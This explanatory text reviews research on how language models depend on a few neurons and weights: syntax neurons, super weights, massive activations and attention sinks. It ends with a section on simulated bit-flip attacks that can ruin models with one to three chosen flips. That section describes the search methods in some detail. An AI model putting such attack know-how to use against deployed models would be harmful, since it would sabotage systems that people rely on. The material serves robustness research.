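*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used the most careful control of the three studies. It ranked the neurons of the gate projection by how far each one's values before the activation function depart from a bell curve. Neurons at the top of this ranking tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs.

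Kong and colleagues set only the negative values of these neurons to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. This is a small change because the SiLU function already shrinks negative values. It turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, and its output never falls below about −0.28. Models can still use the differences between these small values. In Pythia-1.4B, which has a similar activation function, one neuron separated "for" from "the" by giving them different negative values.

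In their main test, Kong and colleagues changed the top 1% of neurons in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, roughly 4,600 in all. They ran two controls for comparison. In the first, they changed a random 1% of neurons. In the second, they changed the lowest-ranked neurons, adding more until perplexity had risen as much as in the main test, which required changing 40% of all neurons. They measured grammar by counting how often the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than its incorrect counterpart.

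| Neurons changed in Llama-3.1-8B | Effect on grammar | Average rise in error on eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Large drop | about 4 points |
| Random 1% | Little effect | no appreciable change |
| Lowest-ranked 40% | Little effect | about 11 points |

The last row shows that the two interventions had the same effect on perplexity but damaged different abilities, so grammar is not just the first thing to suffer when a model gets worse. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the only one of the eight other tests that did not fit this pattern. Error on it rose by 5% after the change to the top neurons and by 2% after the change to the lowest-ranked ones.

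Early layers were the most sensitive. Changing the top 1% in just the first four layers raised errors by 20% on words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negative context. Mistral-7B showed a similar loss of grammar, while Qwen3-8B lost less.

However, the models also became less fluent in general. Changing 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and most of the added errors were in articles, punctuation and auxiliary verbs. These occur in almost every sentence, so a model that gets them wrong can hardly write fluently. The eight other tests would not have revealed ungrammatical writing because they were all multiple choice.

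### Why clean removal is hard

A model has far more functions to perform than neurons, so many neurons serve several functions. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 different neurons for the seven languages, but their counts for each language add up to 34,527, so a neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, probably because they share characters. The 2024 study of multilingualism also found more overlap between languages of the same family.

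The sets of neurons for different relations also overlap. In Llama-2-7B, the sets for a person's mother and father share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons. The sets for a person's occupation and position in a sport share 297, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 11.

The number of neurons two abilities share does not predict how much removing one will damage the other. Removing the neurons linked to which sport a person plays strongly lowered accuracy on the person's position, but removing the position neurons did not have a similar effect on accuracy on the sport. The overlap is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position. If so, removing one ability can damage another that depends on it, even if the two use entirely separate neurons.

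The selection methods compare only the functions that researchers include, so a neuron that separates one relation from 11 others may have another role that nobody tested. Safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, can also depend on a small share of a model's parameters.

### An edit that improved a model

Removing something from a model can also improve it. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT described such a case in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, and asked it to improve the small model's mathematics without training it. GPT-6 could analyse the weights in Python and use up to 50 batches of practice problems.

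Qwen's main problem was repetition. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 93% of its answers ran to the 32,768-token limit. GPT-6 traced the loops to one direction in the residual stream (a fixed pattern across its channels) that the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19 were adding. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of weights in each of these layers. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. According to *Self-WSP* (2026), GPT-6 computed the direction from the model's activations, so it did not work from the weights alone.

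In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-6. The table gives both sets of results in percent, each with the full budget of 50 batches. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test | MIT: intact | MIT: edited by GPT-6 | Kundu: intact | Kundu: edited by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
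| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 | 6.7 | 58.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.8 | 67.1 | 11.6 | 68.2 |
| IFEval | 21.0 | 62.3 | 22.2 | 54.2 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93.0 | 33.1 | 93.3 | 32.7 |

The edits let the model use an ability it already had. In Kundu's test of the intact model, every MATH-500 answer that finished was correct, so the 6.7% score is the share of answers the model finished. The edits also raised the model's IFEval score, so their effect was not limited to mathematics.

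Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, is the control. GPT-6 raised Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Claude's edit lowered the score from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Evidently, neither system could find and remove a small, local cause of ordinary mistakes in mathematics.

Claude fixed the looping in a different place, by changing 6,144 weights at the model's output. This made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely. Claude also scaled down the scores of all tokens, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks the next token. Kundu found that this scaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to 20.9%, accounting for 28% of the total gain, and produced nearly all of the improvement on IFEval.

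The size of the improvement therefore depends on the sampling settings. The intact model scored about 7% at the temperature of 0.6 used in both studies, but 19.6% in a single run at 1.0. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the gain to stopping the loops, and cites an analysis in which the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

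*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an AI system may find a successful edit by search, without understanding the network. In Kundu's work, edits to the middle layers and edits to the output each stopped the loops, so the success of either edit does not show where the fault began. Such repairs are still unusual. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several AI systems on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights, and concluded that the systems cannot yet patch language models.

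## Why a few parameters matter so much

Removing a single weight can ruin Llama-7B, whereas researchers had to remove thousands of neurons to weaken a model's Chinese. The weight matters so much mainly because it helps create a massive activation, a value that attention heads in most later layers rely on. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documented such values in models from several developers, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. In March 2026, Sun and colleagues explained how massive activations form, what they do and how they disappear.

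### From an early block to a late one

Massive activations appear suddenly in an early feed-forward block, which Sun and colleagues call a step-up block. Before that block, the affected tokens look like any others. The block adds extreme values to a few of their channels. The residual stream is a running sum, so these values stay there, and later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

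In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the feed-forward block of layer 7 creates the massive activations, and the feed-forward blocks of layers 35 and 36 remove them. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that most critical neurons are in the down projections of the first and last few layers.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single layer in each model is responsible for massive activations. They place it at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Their own removal test complicates this claim. When they removed the feed-forward block of the corresponding layer in Qwen3-4B, a massive activation still formed in the middle layers, although it later faded. When they removed only the normalisation before the block, the activation was smaller but persisted.

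Other measurements also differ on the location. Sun and colleagues found two step-up blocks in Qwen2.5-7B, in layers 4 and 5. *House of Cards* puts the origin at layer 2 in Llama-3-8B, while Shi and colleagues put it at layer 6 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. One early layer usually seems to produce most of the increase, but the layer a study identifies may depend on how it measures the onset.

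The first token of a text almost always carries a massive activation. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them produced one. The token's position causes this. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies a fixed matrix to it, whatever text follows. In the early layers, this steers its vector towards a direction that the step-up block amplifies. Full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations in the same way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

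Mistral-7B is a partial exception. According to *House of Cards*, its massive activation occurs at the first full stop, unless the text begins with the special start token.

### The quadratic amplifier

A feed-forward block can single out one token because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. For tokens with massive activations, the gate's value is large and positive, and SiLU leaves such values almost unchanged. The output in channel k is then approximately

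output_k ≈ Σ W_down(k, i) × (gate row i · h) × (up row i · h)

where h is the normalised input and the sum runs over the neurons i of the expanded middle stage.

Suppose the model has four channels and one middle neuron. The neuron's gate row and up row are both (2, 2, 2, 2), and its weight in the down projection is 5. Normalisation gives every input a length of √4 = 2.

| Normalised input | Cosine with the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) | Gate value | Up value | Output |
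|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 320 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the cosine cuts the output to a quarter. The block also responds in only one direction. For the input (−1, −1, −1, −1), SiLU shrinks the gate's value from −8 to about −0.003, so the output is about 0.1.

Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B a single direction dominates the sum for each channel with massive activations. If s is a vector of length 1 in that direction and λ is the gain, the output is about λ(s · h)². A normalised vector with d channels has length √d, so s · h = √d cos θ, and

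output ≈ λ × d × cos² θ

The paper prints the last step as λ√d cos θ, which leaves out the square. In the example, λ is 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The corrected formula gives 320 for the first input, which matches the table, while the printed one gives 160.

The square matters much more in a real model. With 4,096 channels, a vector in a random direction has an average cos² θ of 1/4,096, so its output is about λ. A perfectly aligned vector produces 4,096 times as much. The block can therefore create a huge value for one token while barely affecting the others.

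The gain depends on a few weights. For these channels, Sun and colleagues found unusually large entries in the down projection of Llama-2-7B, paired with gate and up rows that point in nearly the same direction. A super weight is one of these large entries. In the example, setting the 5 to zero removes the whole output, whatever the gate and up rows contain.

Removing the right gate and up rows should do similar damage, and *House of Cards* tested this in three Llama models. It found the five middle neurons with the largest values for the start token in one early layer, and set their gate and up rows to zero. In Llama-3-8B, that removes about 41,000 weights. A second test kept only those five rows in each of the gate and up matrices and zeroed the rest. The table gives perplexity on text from Wikipedia.

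| Model | Intact | Five rows zeroed | All other rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 104.57 | 10.15 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.68 | 11,136 | 3.47 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41 | 1,786 | 2.47 |

Zeroing the thousands of other rows did far less harm. The model still works when most tokens skip one feed-forward block, because the residual stream carries their vectors past it, but the model fails without the massive activation that the block creates.

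In Mixtral, the router sends the start token mainly to one expert in the layer where massive activations form. This helps explain why removing a single super expert does so much damage.

### From a huge value to an attention sink

Each attention block normalises its input, which makes tokens with massive activations nearly identical. For example, normalisation turns both (1000, 500, 2, −1) and (2000, 1000, −3, 4) into about (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.00). The last two channels, which held whatever distinguished the two tokens, are now close to zero. In real models, the channels with massive activations also keep nearly fixed ratios, so the normalised vector hardly changes from one text to another. Sun and colleagues describe it as an implicit parameter of the model.

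A nearly constant vector produces a nearly constant key. In some heads, the queries of most tokens match this key better than any other, and the token with this key becomes an attention sink. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, even when none of the tokens contain information useful to that head. If the sink's score is 8 higher than the score of each of 1,000 other tokens, softmax gives it e⁸ / (e⁸ + 1,000), or about 75% of the attention.

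Without the massive activation, these heads may lose their sink and spread their attention over ordinary tokens. They would then add information to the residual stream that they normally leave out.

Shi and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They masked the largest channels of the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B, but only in the input to attention. Accuracy fell from 80.30% to 49.24% on PIQA and from 86.69% to 29.10% on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. Both scores are close to chance. However, they masked at least a tenth of the channels, and masking the same number at random also lowered ARC-Challenge accuracy, to 57.52%, perhaps because random selections across many layers often include the important channels.

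### Why errors on large channels do more harm

Massive activations also help explain why a small fault can have a large effect. If an error changes a weight by ΔW, the neuron's sum changes by x × ΔW, where x is the weight's input, so a very large x magnifies even a small error.

Removing a weight sets ΔW = −W, so the output changes by −xW, which depends on the input x as well as the weight. A very large weight with a small input can therefore be harmless to remove, as the largest weights were in five of the models that Subramanian and colleagues tested. When a bit flip corrupts a weight, however, the flipped bit determines ΔW, so corrupting even a tiny weight can do great harm if its input is large.

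Liu and Chen traced fatal bit flips in OPT-125M to weights that multiply channel 706, whose values are unusually large. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight with a scale of 0.01 changes the weight by 1.28. On channel 706, where values reach about 6, that changes the output by about 7.7, compared with at most about 0.26 on a typical neighbouring channel. The matrix has 3,072 weights that multiply channel 706, which helps explain how one small model could have an estimated 180 fatal bits. Liu and Chen's defence, based on this pattern, uses a rotation to spread large values over many channels.

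Normalisation limits the amplification in some matrices. Apart from learned scaling, no entry of a normalised vector can exceed √d, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 channels. The down projection has no such limit because its inputs are unnormalised products.

### Models that need massive activations and models that don't

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, tested whether all models rely on massive activations, which they defined as activations above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They set these activations either to zero or to their average over other texts, at the layer where they first appeared. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

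| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the values to their averages barely changed perplexity in any model. The models that collapse therefore need these large values, but the small variations in them from text to text carry little useful information.

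These results help interpret Subramanian and colleagues' removal tests. Zeroing the two largest weights in Llama-3.2-3B had no effect, but the model clearly depends on massive activations, so it probably has critical weights elsewhere. Gemma-2-9B also kept working without its largest weights, but it barely depends on its massive activations, so it may have no super weight at all.

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Models whose massive activations rise suddenly, stay level and then fall suddenly tended to degrade most. In Falcon-2-11B, the values grow in several steps, and removing them did little harm. Perhaps more weights contribute when the growth is gradual. But Gemma-7B collapsed without following the usual pattern. They also found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

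The OPT result also suggests that large activations can be dangerous even when they aren't useful. OPT-6.7B performed just as well after its massive activations disappeared, yet a bit flip on a large channel ruined the smaller OPT-125M. No one seems to have run both tests on the same OPT model.

### How massive activations form during training

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026), McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos reported how these values develop. They trained models with 51 million to 380 million parameters. They also examined copies of the open Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training.

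Chance largely determines which channels become massive. Three copies of Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting points, had no channel in common among their top three. The top channels are settled early in training. In one copy, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

The other large channels then shrink. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three channels' share of the token's squared length grew from 55% to 99%. McClendon and colleagues could not find out why some large channels stay large and others shrink.

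They also continued training the 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined.

Across different settings, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient. A simple balance would produce this relationship. If the optimiser's push weakens as the activation m grows, in proportion to 1/m, and the pull of decay grows in proportion to m, the two are equal when

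c / m = λ × m, so m = √(c / λ)

Here λ is the decay coefficient, and quadrupling it halves the peak. McClendon and colleagues inferred the 1/m term from the measured peaks, so the formula's match to those peaks is not an independent prediction. The formula also does not explain the later decline, during which, at the usual decay setting, the weights that write to the channel kept growing.

The optimiser, AdamW, keeps the large channels from shrinking away. It divides each gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a tiny but persistent gradient can still produce a substantial step. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients were far too weak to offset weight decay on the large channels, but AdamW's scaling made them strong enough.

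Large activations may also have a function during training. Many later tokens attend to an attention sink, so it receives gradients from all of them. Normalisation divides those gradients by the size of the token's vector, so a larger vector receives a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time and found that the gradient changed in line with the size of the whole vector. No single channel had a special effect in the 51-million-parameter model, where the biggest channel contributes only about 5% of that size.

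Another possible benefit is resistance to adversarial inputs, which an attacker changes slightly to cause a mistake. In November 2026, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argued that massive activations move a network's inputs away from the points where its neurons switch on or off. For a simple neuron with weights w and bias b, the distance to that boundary is

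distance = |w · x + b| / length of w

With w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the input (1, −0.9) is 0.07 from the boundary, so a tiny change can switch the neuron. The input (100, −0.9) is about 70 from the boundary.

Fahradyan and colleagues removed the largest activations from several trained networks. The table shows the results for a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare and for Pythia-160M. Stability is the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack.

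| Model and activations set to zero | Accuracy (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT, none | 63.48 | 59.38 |
| Small GPT, largest 4 | 25.98 | 1.95 |
| Small GPT, random 4 | 63.67 | 57.30 |
| Pythia-160M, none | 41.21 | 6.64 |
| Pythia-160M, largest 6 | 21.09 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M, random 6 | 40.55 | 6.05 |

The random controls show that it matters which activations are removed. But removing the largest ones more than halved the small GPT's accuracy, and a badly damaged model may be unstable for many reasons. The mathematical argument also leaves out attention and normalisation. The study shows that large activations and robustness often appear together, but it is weaker evidence that models develop large activations because they improve robustness.

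### Architecture, optimiser and weight decay

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of what causes massive activations in language models. They trained Llama-style models with about seven billion parameters from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time. They counted an attention head as having an attention sink if one token in the first half of a 64-token text drew more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

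| Change to the recipe | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Simpler feed-forward block (GeLU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation after each block, input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
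| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Several of these designs shrank the largest activation by 86 to 98% without making perplexity worse. Massive activations are therefore not essential to a language model, though many existing models collapse without them. Each design has only one reported result, so differences of 0.1 in perplexity could be due to chance.

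The runs also show that massive activations and attention sinks can change independently. DynamicTanh squeezes each channel into a fixed range separately, so one huge channel can't suppress the others. It nearly eliminated massive activations but left more heads with sinks than the standard recipe did. Training only on later positions reduced sinks but made the largest activation ten times as large.

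An input-dependent gate on each attention head's output reduced both massive activations and attention sinks. It lets the model turn down a head's output directly, so the head no longer needs a sink to absorb unwanted attention. A fixed gate, which can't respond to the text, left both in place.

Experiments support architecture most strongly as a cause of massive activations, since changing it can nearly remove them, but no single component is essential. When Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with attention, massive activations still appeared at a smaller size, so the quadratic amplifier produces them efficiently but isn't required. Fahradyan and colleagues found unusually large activations even in image classifiers without attention, but these may not be the same phenomenon because the study did not use the usual threshold of 100.

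*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) instead emphasises the role of softmax. It reports that adding an explicit, context-dependent scaling factor to attention removed the outliers and made models easier to train and compress. This agrees with the result for gates, because both changes give an attention head another way to reduce its output.

The optimiser appears to matter too. In a 2025 study cited by McClendon and colleagues, Park and colleagues replaced Adam, from which AdamW derives, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, which may explain why the large values settle in a few channels.

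Weight decay mainly limits the size of massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained without it, the activations were about three times as large, which agrees with smaller experiments by McClendon and colleagues. If weight decay were the original cause, removing it should have eliminated the activations.

Extra normalisation does not always keep activations small. Gemma 3 normalises the output of its blocks, but Owen and colleagues report that its activations can exceed 65,536, too large for half precision. Earlier investigators traced these large values to the output normalisation itself. Sun and colleagues' result may therefore depend on other details of the recipe.

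### Whether models without massive activations are harder to break

No published study seems to have trained a model to suppress massive activations and then tested whether removing a few chosen weights still ruins it. Sun and colleagues measured how well their altered models predict text but did not remove weights from them.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They used five methods to choose damaging bits, took the top 64 from each, and flipped them one at a time. In Llama-2-7B, 69 of the 320 flips raised perplexity to at least 1,000, compared with 58 in Mistral-7B and only three in Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that differences in activation outliers may partly explain these results.

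That fits Owen and colleagues' results, in which Gemma-2-2B degraded much less than the other two models after losing its massive activations. But its perplexity still rose more than twelvefold, so it depends on them somewhat. The models also differ in size and training, and the search methods may work less well on Gemma.

A fair test would compare otherwise identical models, such as Sun and colleagues' versions with and without extra normalisation. It would also need a search that does not rely on activation spikes, because the usual search for super weights would find nothing in a model without spikes, even if that model had other critical weights. Wesel's failure to find super weights in Moonlight therefore does not prove that the model is hard to break.

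### What remains unexplained

Restoring the massive activation in Llama-7B after removing its super weight recovered only part of the lost performance. This is more puzzling because Owen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in the closely related Llama-2-7B with their averages, and perplexity stayed at 5.13. A constant value is therefore enough as long as the weights are intact. This makes it more likely that the super weight's smaller effects on ordinary tokens also matter. Alternatively, the restoration may have missed massive activations on later tokens, such as full stops.

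The mechanism only partly explains why some models collapse after losing one weight while others must lose several neurons together. Sun and colleagues found that channels with massive activations respond to nearly the same direction, so one token can trigger them all, and the remaining channels may compensate for any that are removed. McClendon and colleagues observed such redundancy in Pythia-410M at step 16,000. Removing one large channel reduced attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but removing three together reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

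A comparison in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports the same explanation. LLaDA-8B, which does not write strictly from left to right, has one channel up to five times as large as the next largest, and removing that channel makes the model repeat itself endlessly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top five channels are similar in size, and removing the largest reduces accuracy only slightly. None of this explains why Qwen2.5-32B collapses only after 45 neurons are removed.

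Removing neurons can also damage a model without directly disabling a sink. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that pruning feed-forward neurons from GPT-2 collapsed the early residual stream into a few directions. The later attention heads were intact but could no longer identify the tokens in the text.

Some large channels instead make common words more likely. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined these outlier channels in the last layer. Setting them to zero greatly reduced the accuracy of most models tested and usually made their predictions more varied. By contrast, removing the super weight from Llama-7B made common words more likely.

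## Simulated attacks that change stored bits

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes chosen bits of a model's stored weights instead of removing weights. Most researchers simulate these attacks in software by flipping bits in their own copy of a model and measuring the damage. A few have also flipped bits in physical memory.

### Why a flipped bit can do more harm than a missing weight

The table compares removing a small weight with flipping its most damaging bit. The INT8 weight has a scale of 0.01, so a stored value of 3 stands for 0.03.

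| Format and weight | Change if removed | Value after the flip | Change after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, 0.01 | 0.01 | about 655 | about 655 |
| BF16, 0.01 | 0.01 | about 3 × 10³⁶ | about 3 × 10³⁶ |
| INT8, stored as 3 | 0.03 | −1.25 (stored as −125) | 1.28 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 2¹⁶ (65,536) in FP16 and by 2¹²⁸ in BF16. In both formats, the same flip turns a weight that pruning has set to zero into 2.

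INT8 weights normally use two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 3 is stored as 00000011, and flipping the top bit gives 10000011, or −128 + 2 + 1 = −125. This flip always changes the stored value by 128, whereas removing a weight sets it to zero and so changes it by its own size. The flip is about 43 times as large a change as removal for a weight stored as 3, but only 1.28 times as large for a weight stored as 100.

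Floating-point formats have a separate sign bit, and flipping it turns 0.01 into −0.01, which is only twice the change that removing the weight would make. Such flips do little harm. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen-1.8B still had 94% accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative after 500 sign flips. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports no noticeable effect from flipping the top bit (the sign) in 500 weights of a Llama model stored in 4-bit floating point (FP4). Flipping whichever bit changed each weight most lowered the same model's accuracy sharply with only 40 flips. The damage depends much more on how far the flips move the weights than on how many flips there are.

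The largest changes can also make a program fail outright. If a weight is between 1 and 2, flipping its top exponent bit sets every exponent bit to one. The format reserves this pattern for infinity and for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the result for 1.5 as about 3.1 × 10³⁸, but the correct result is "not a number". A BF16 weight of 3 × 10³⁶ is a valid number, but it can produce activations that overflow when normalisation squares them. An operator would quickly notice a program that returns such errors, so several later attacks avoid these flips.

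### From image classifiers to language models

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) studied networks that classify photographs in *Bit-Flip Attack*. They found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen floating-point weight was enough to ruin ResNet-18, a widely used classifier. They considered this too easy and turned to weights stored as INT8, a format that limits how large a weight can be.

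In the INT8 version of ResNet-18, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But 13 chosen flips, out of 93 million bits, lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. A similar collapse took 11 flips in the larger ResNet-50 and 17 in the older AlexNet. Rakin and colleagues chose the bits by using gradients to estimate which flips would raise the loss most, testing the best candidates, keeping the most damaging one and repeating the search.

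The position of the flipped bits mattered in these networks too. Flipping 20 bits in the first layer of a classifier called VGG16 reduced its accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories, while flipping 20 bits in the last layer left it at 85%. Storing weights with fewer bits did not consistently protect the networks. Most attacks on small ResNets needed fewer than 20 flips across versions with 4, 6 and 8 bits per weight.

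Five years later, *AttentionBreaker* (2024) applied the idea to language models with a search method called GenBFA. The method starts with a large set of damaging bit flips and uses an evolutionary algorithm to discard the unnecessary ones. For an INT8 version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three flips remained. They raised the model's perplexity from 12.6 to about 472,000 and lowered its MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the damaged model must have stopped giving valid answers.

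Wang and colleagues included this method among the five in their single-flip tests. In Llama-2-7B, 61 of its 64 flips raised perplexity to at least 1,000, compared with 48 in Mistral-7B and none in Gemma-2-2B. One flip is therefore often enough where *AttentionBreaker* used three, though not in every model. The search that Rakin and colleagues had designed for image classifiers did find three bits in Gemma-2-2B that raised perplexity this far, so that model is vulnerable too.

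Only one of these 64 flips cut Llama-2-7B's MMLU accuracy by at least half, compared with 62 in Mistral-7B. Much of this difference comes from the models' starting scores. Llama-2-7B scored 47.1% when intact, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing is a relative drop of 47%, just short of half. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so falling to 25% is a relative drop of 61%.

For 60 of the 64 flips, Llama-2-7B's most probable token was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. Its accuracy would have fallen much further if Wang and colleagues had counted these as wrong, so they presumably compared only the probabilities of the four letters. A different marking method could explain why *AttentionBreaker* reports 0% accuracy for what may be similar damage.

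### Ruining a model with one flip

Guo and colleagues looked for single flips that ruin a model without creating an extreme weight. In their attack, SBFA, a flipped weight must stay between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer. For example, if the weights in a layer range from −1 to 1, a flip may turn 0.5 into −0.5 but not into 32,768. This avoids numerical errors and makes the change harder to detect.

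Seven models were tested on 100 MMLU questions at a time. The table gives accuracy before and after one bit flip, and the number of critical bits, which are bits that push accuracy below 25% when flipped alone. The last two columns are for INT8 versions of the models, which still keep a few parameters, such as normalisation weights, in floating point.

| Model | BF16 accuracy (%) | Critical bits, BF16 | Critical bits, INT8 weights only | Critical bits, INT8 model with its floating-point parameters |
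|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 → 0 | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69 → 0 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 → 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 → 0 | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68 → 0 | 52 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72 → 0 | 22 | none | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 → 0 | 40 | 2 | 2 |

Flipping a single bit was enough to ruin each BF16 model tested. INT8 weights were harder to exploit, and in Gemma-3-12B no single flip in an INT8 weight was enough. But when the search included the floating-point parameters in the INT8 version of that model, it found 22 critical bits. Quantising most of a model therefore does not protect the few parameters that remain in floating point.

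The counts of critical bits are a poor basis for ranking models. Guo and colleagues tested only the 100 most promising flips in each search, so the counts omit any critical bits outside that shortlist. They also reported the best of three runs. For the INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report four critical bits in one place and 39 in another.

Bit flips chosen using MMLU also damaged other abilities. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 62% to 0%. The damage again looked milder on a multiple-choice test, ARC-Easy, where the score fell from 83% to 41% and guessing scores 25%.

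In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (October 2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues reported a similar result for models stored in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. They searched quantised Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that flipping one bit could reduce accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. Smaller models were more vulnerable than larger ones.

The controls are hard to interpret. Models with random flips averaged 57.3%, compared with 5.2% for one group with deliberately chosen flips. If the intact models in this comparison also scored 73.5%, the random flips lowered the score by 16 points, far more than in other studies. But the control models may have scored lower before any bits were flipped.

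Yan and colleagues also compared flips in different parts of the file. Flips in the header or metadata gave an accuracy of exactly 0 and a perplexity of exactly 100, which look like placeholder values for a file that no longer loads. Among flips in the weights, those in feed-forward blocks gave the lowest average accuracy, at 18.3%, followed by the output layer at 24.3%, attention at 29.3% and the embedding table at 38.1%. They nevertheless describe attention and the output layer as the most sensitive areas.

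### Why attacks find more critical places than removal does

Removal experiments have found only a few critical weights in each model, mostly in the down projections of early layers, but Guo and colleagues found critical bits across many layers and several types of parameter. The main reason is that corrupting even a small weight can do great harm if its input is large, whereas removing a weight usually does great harm only if both the weight and its input are large.

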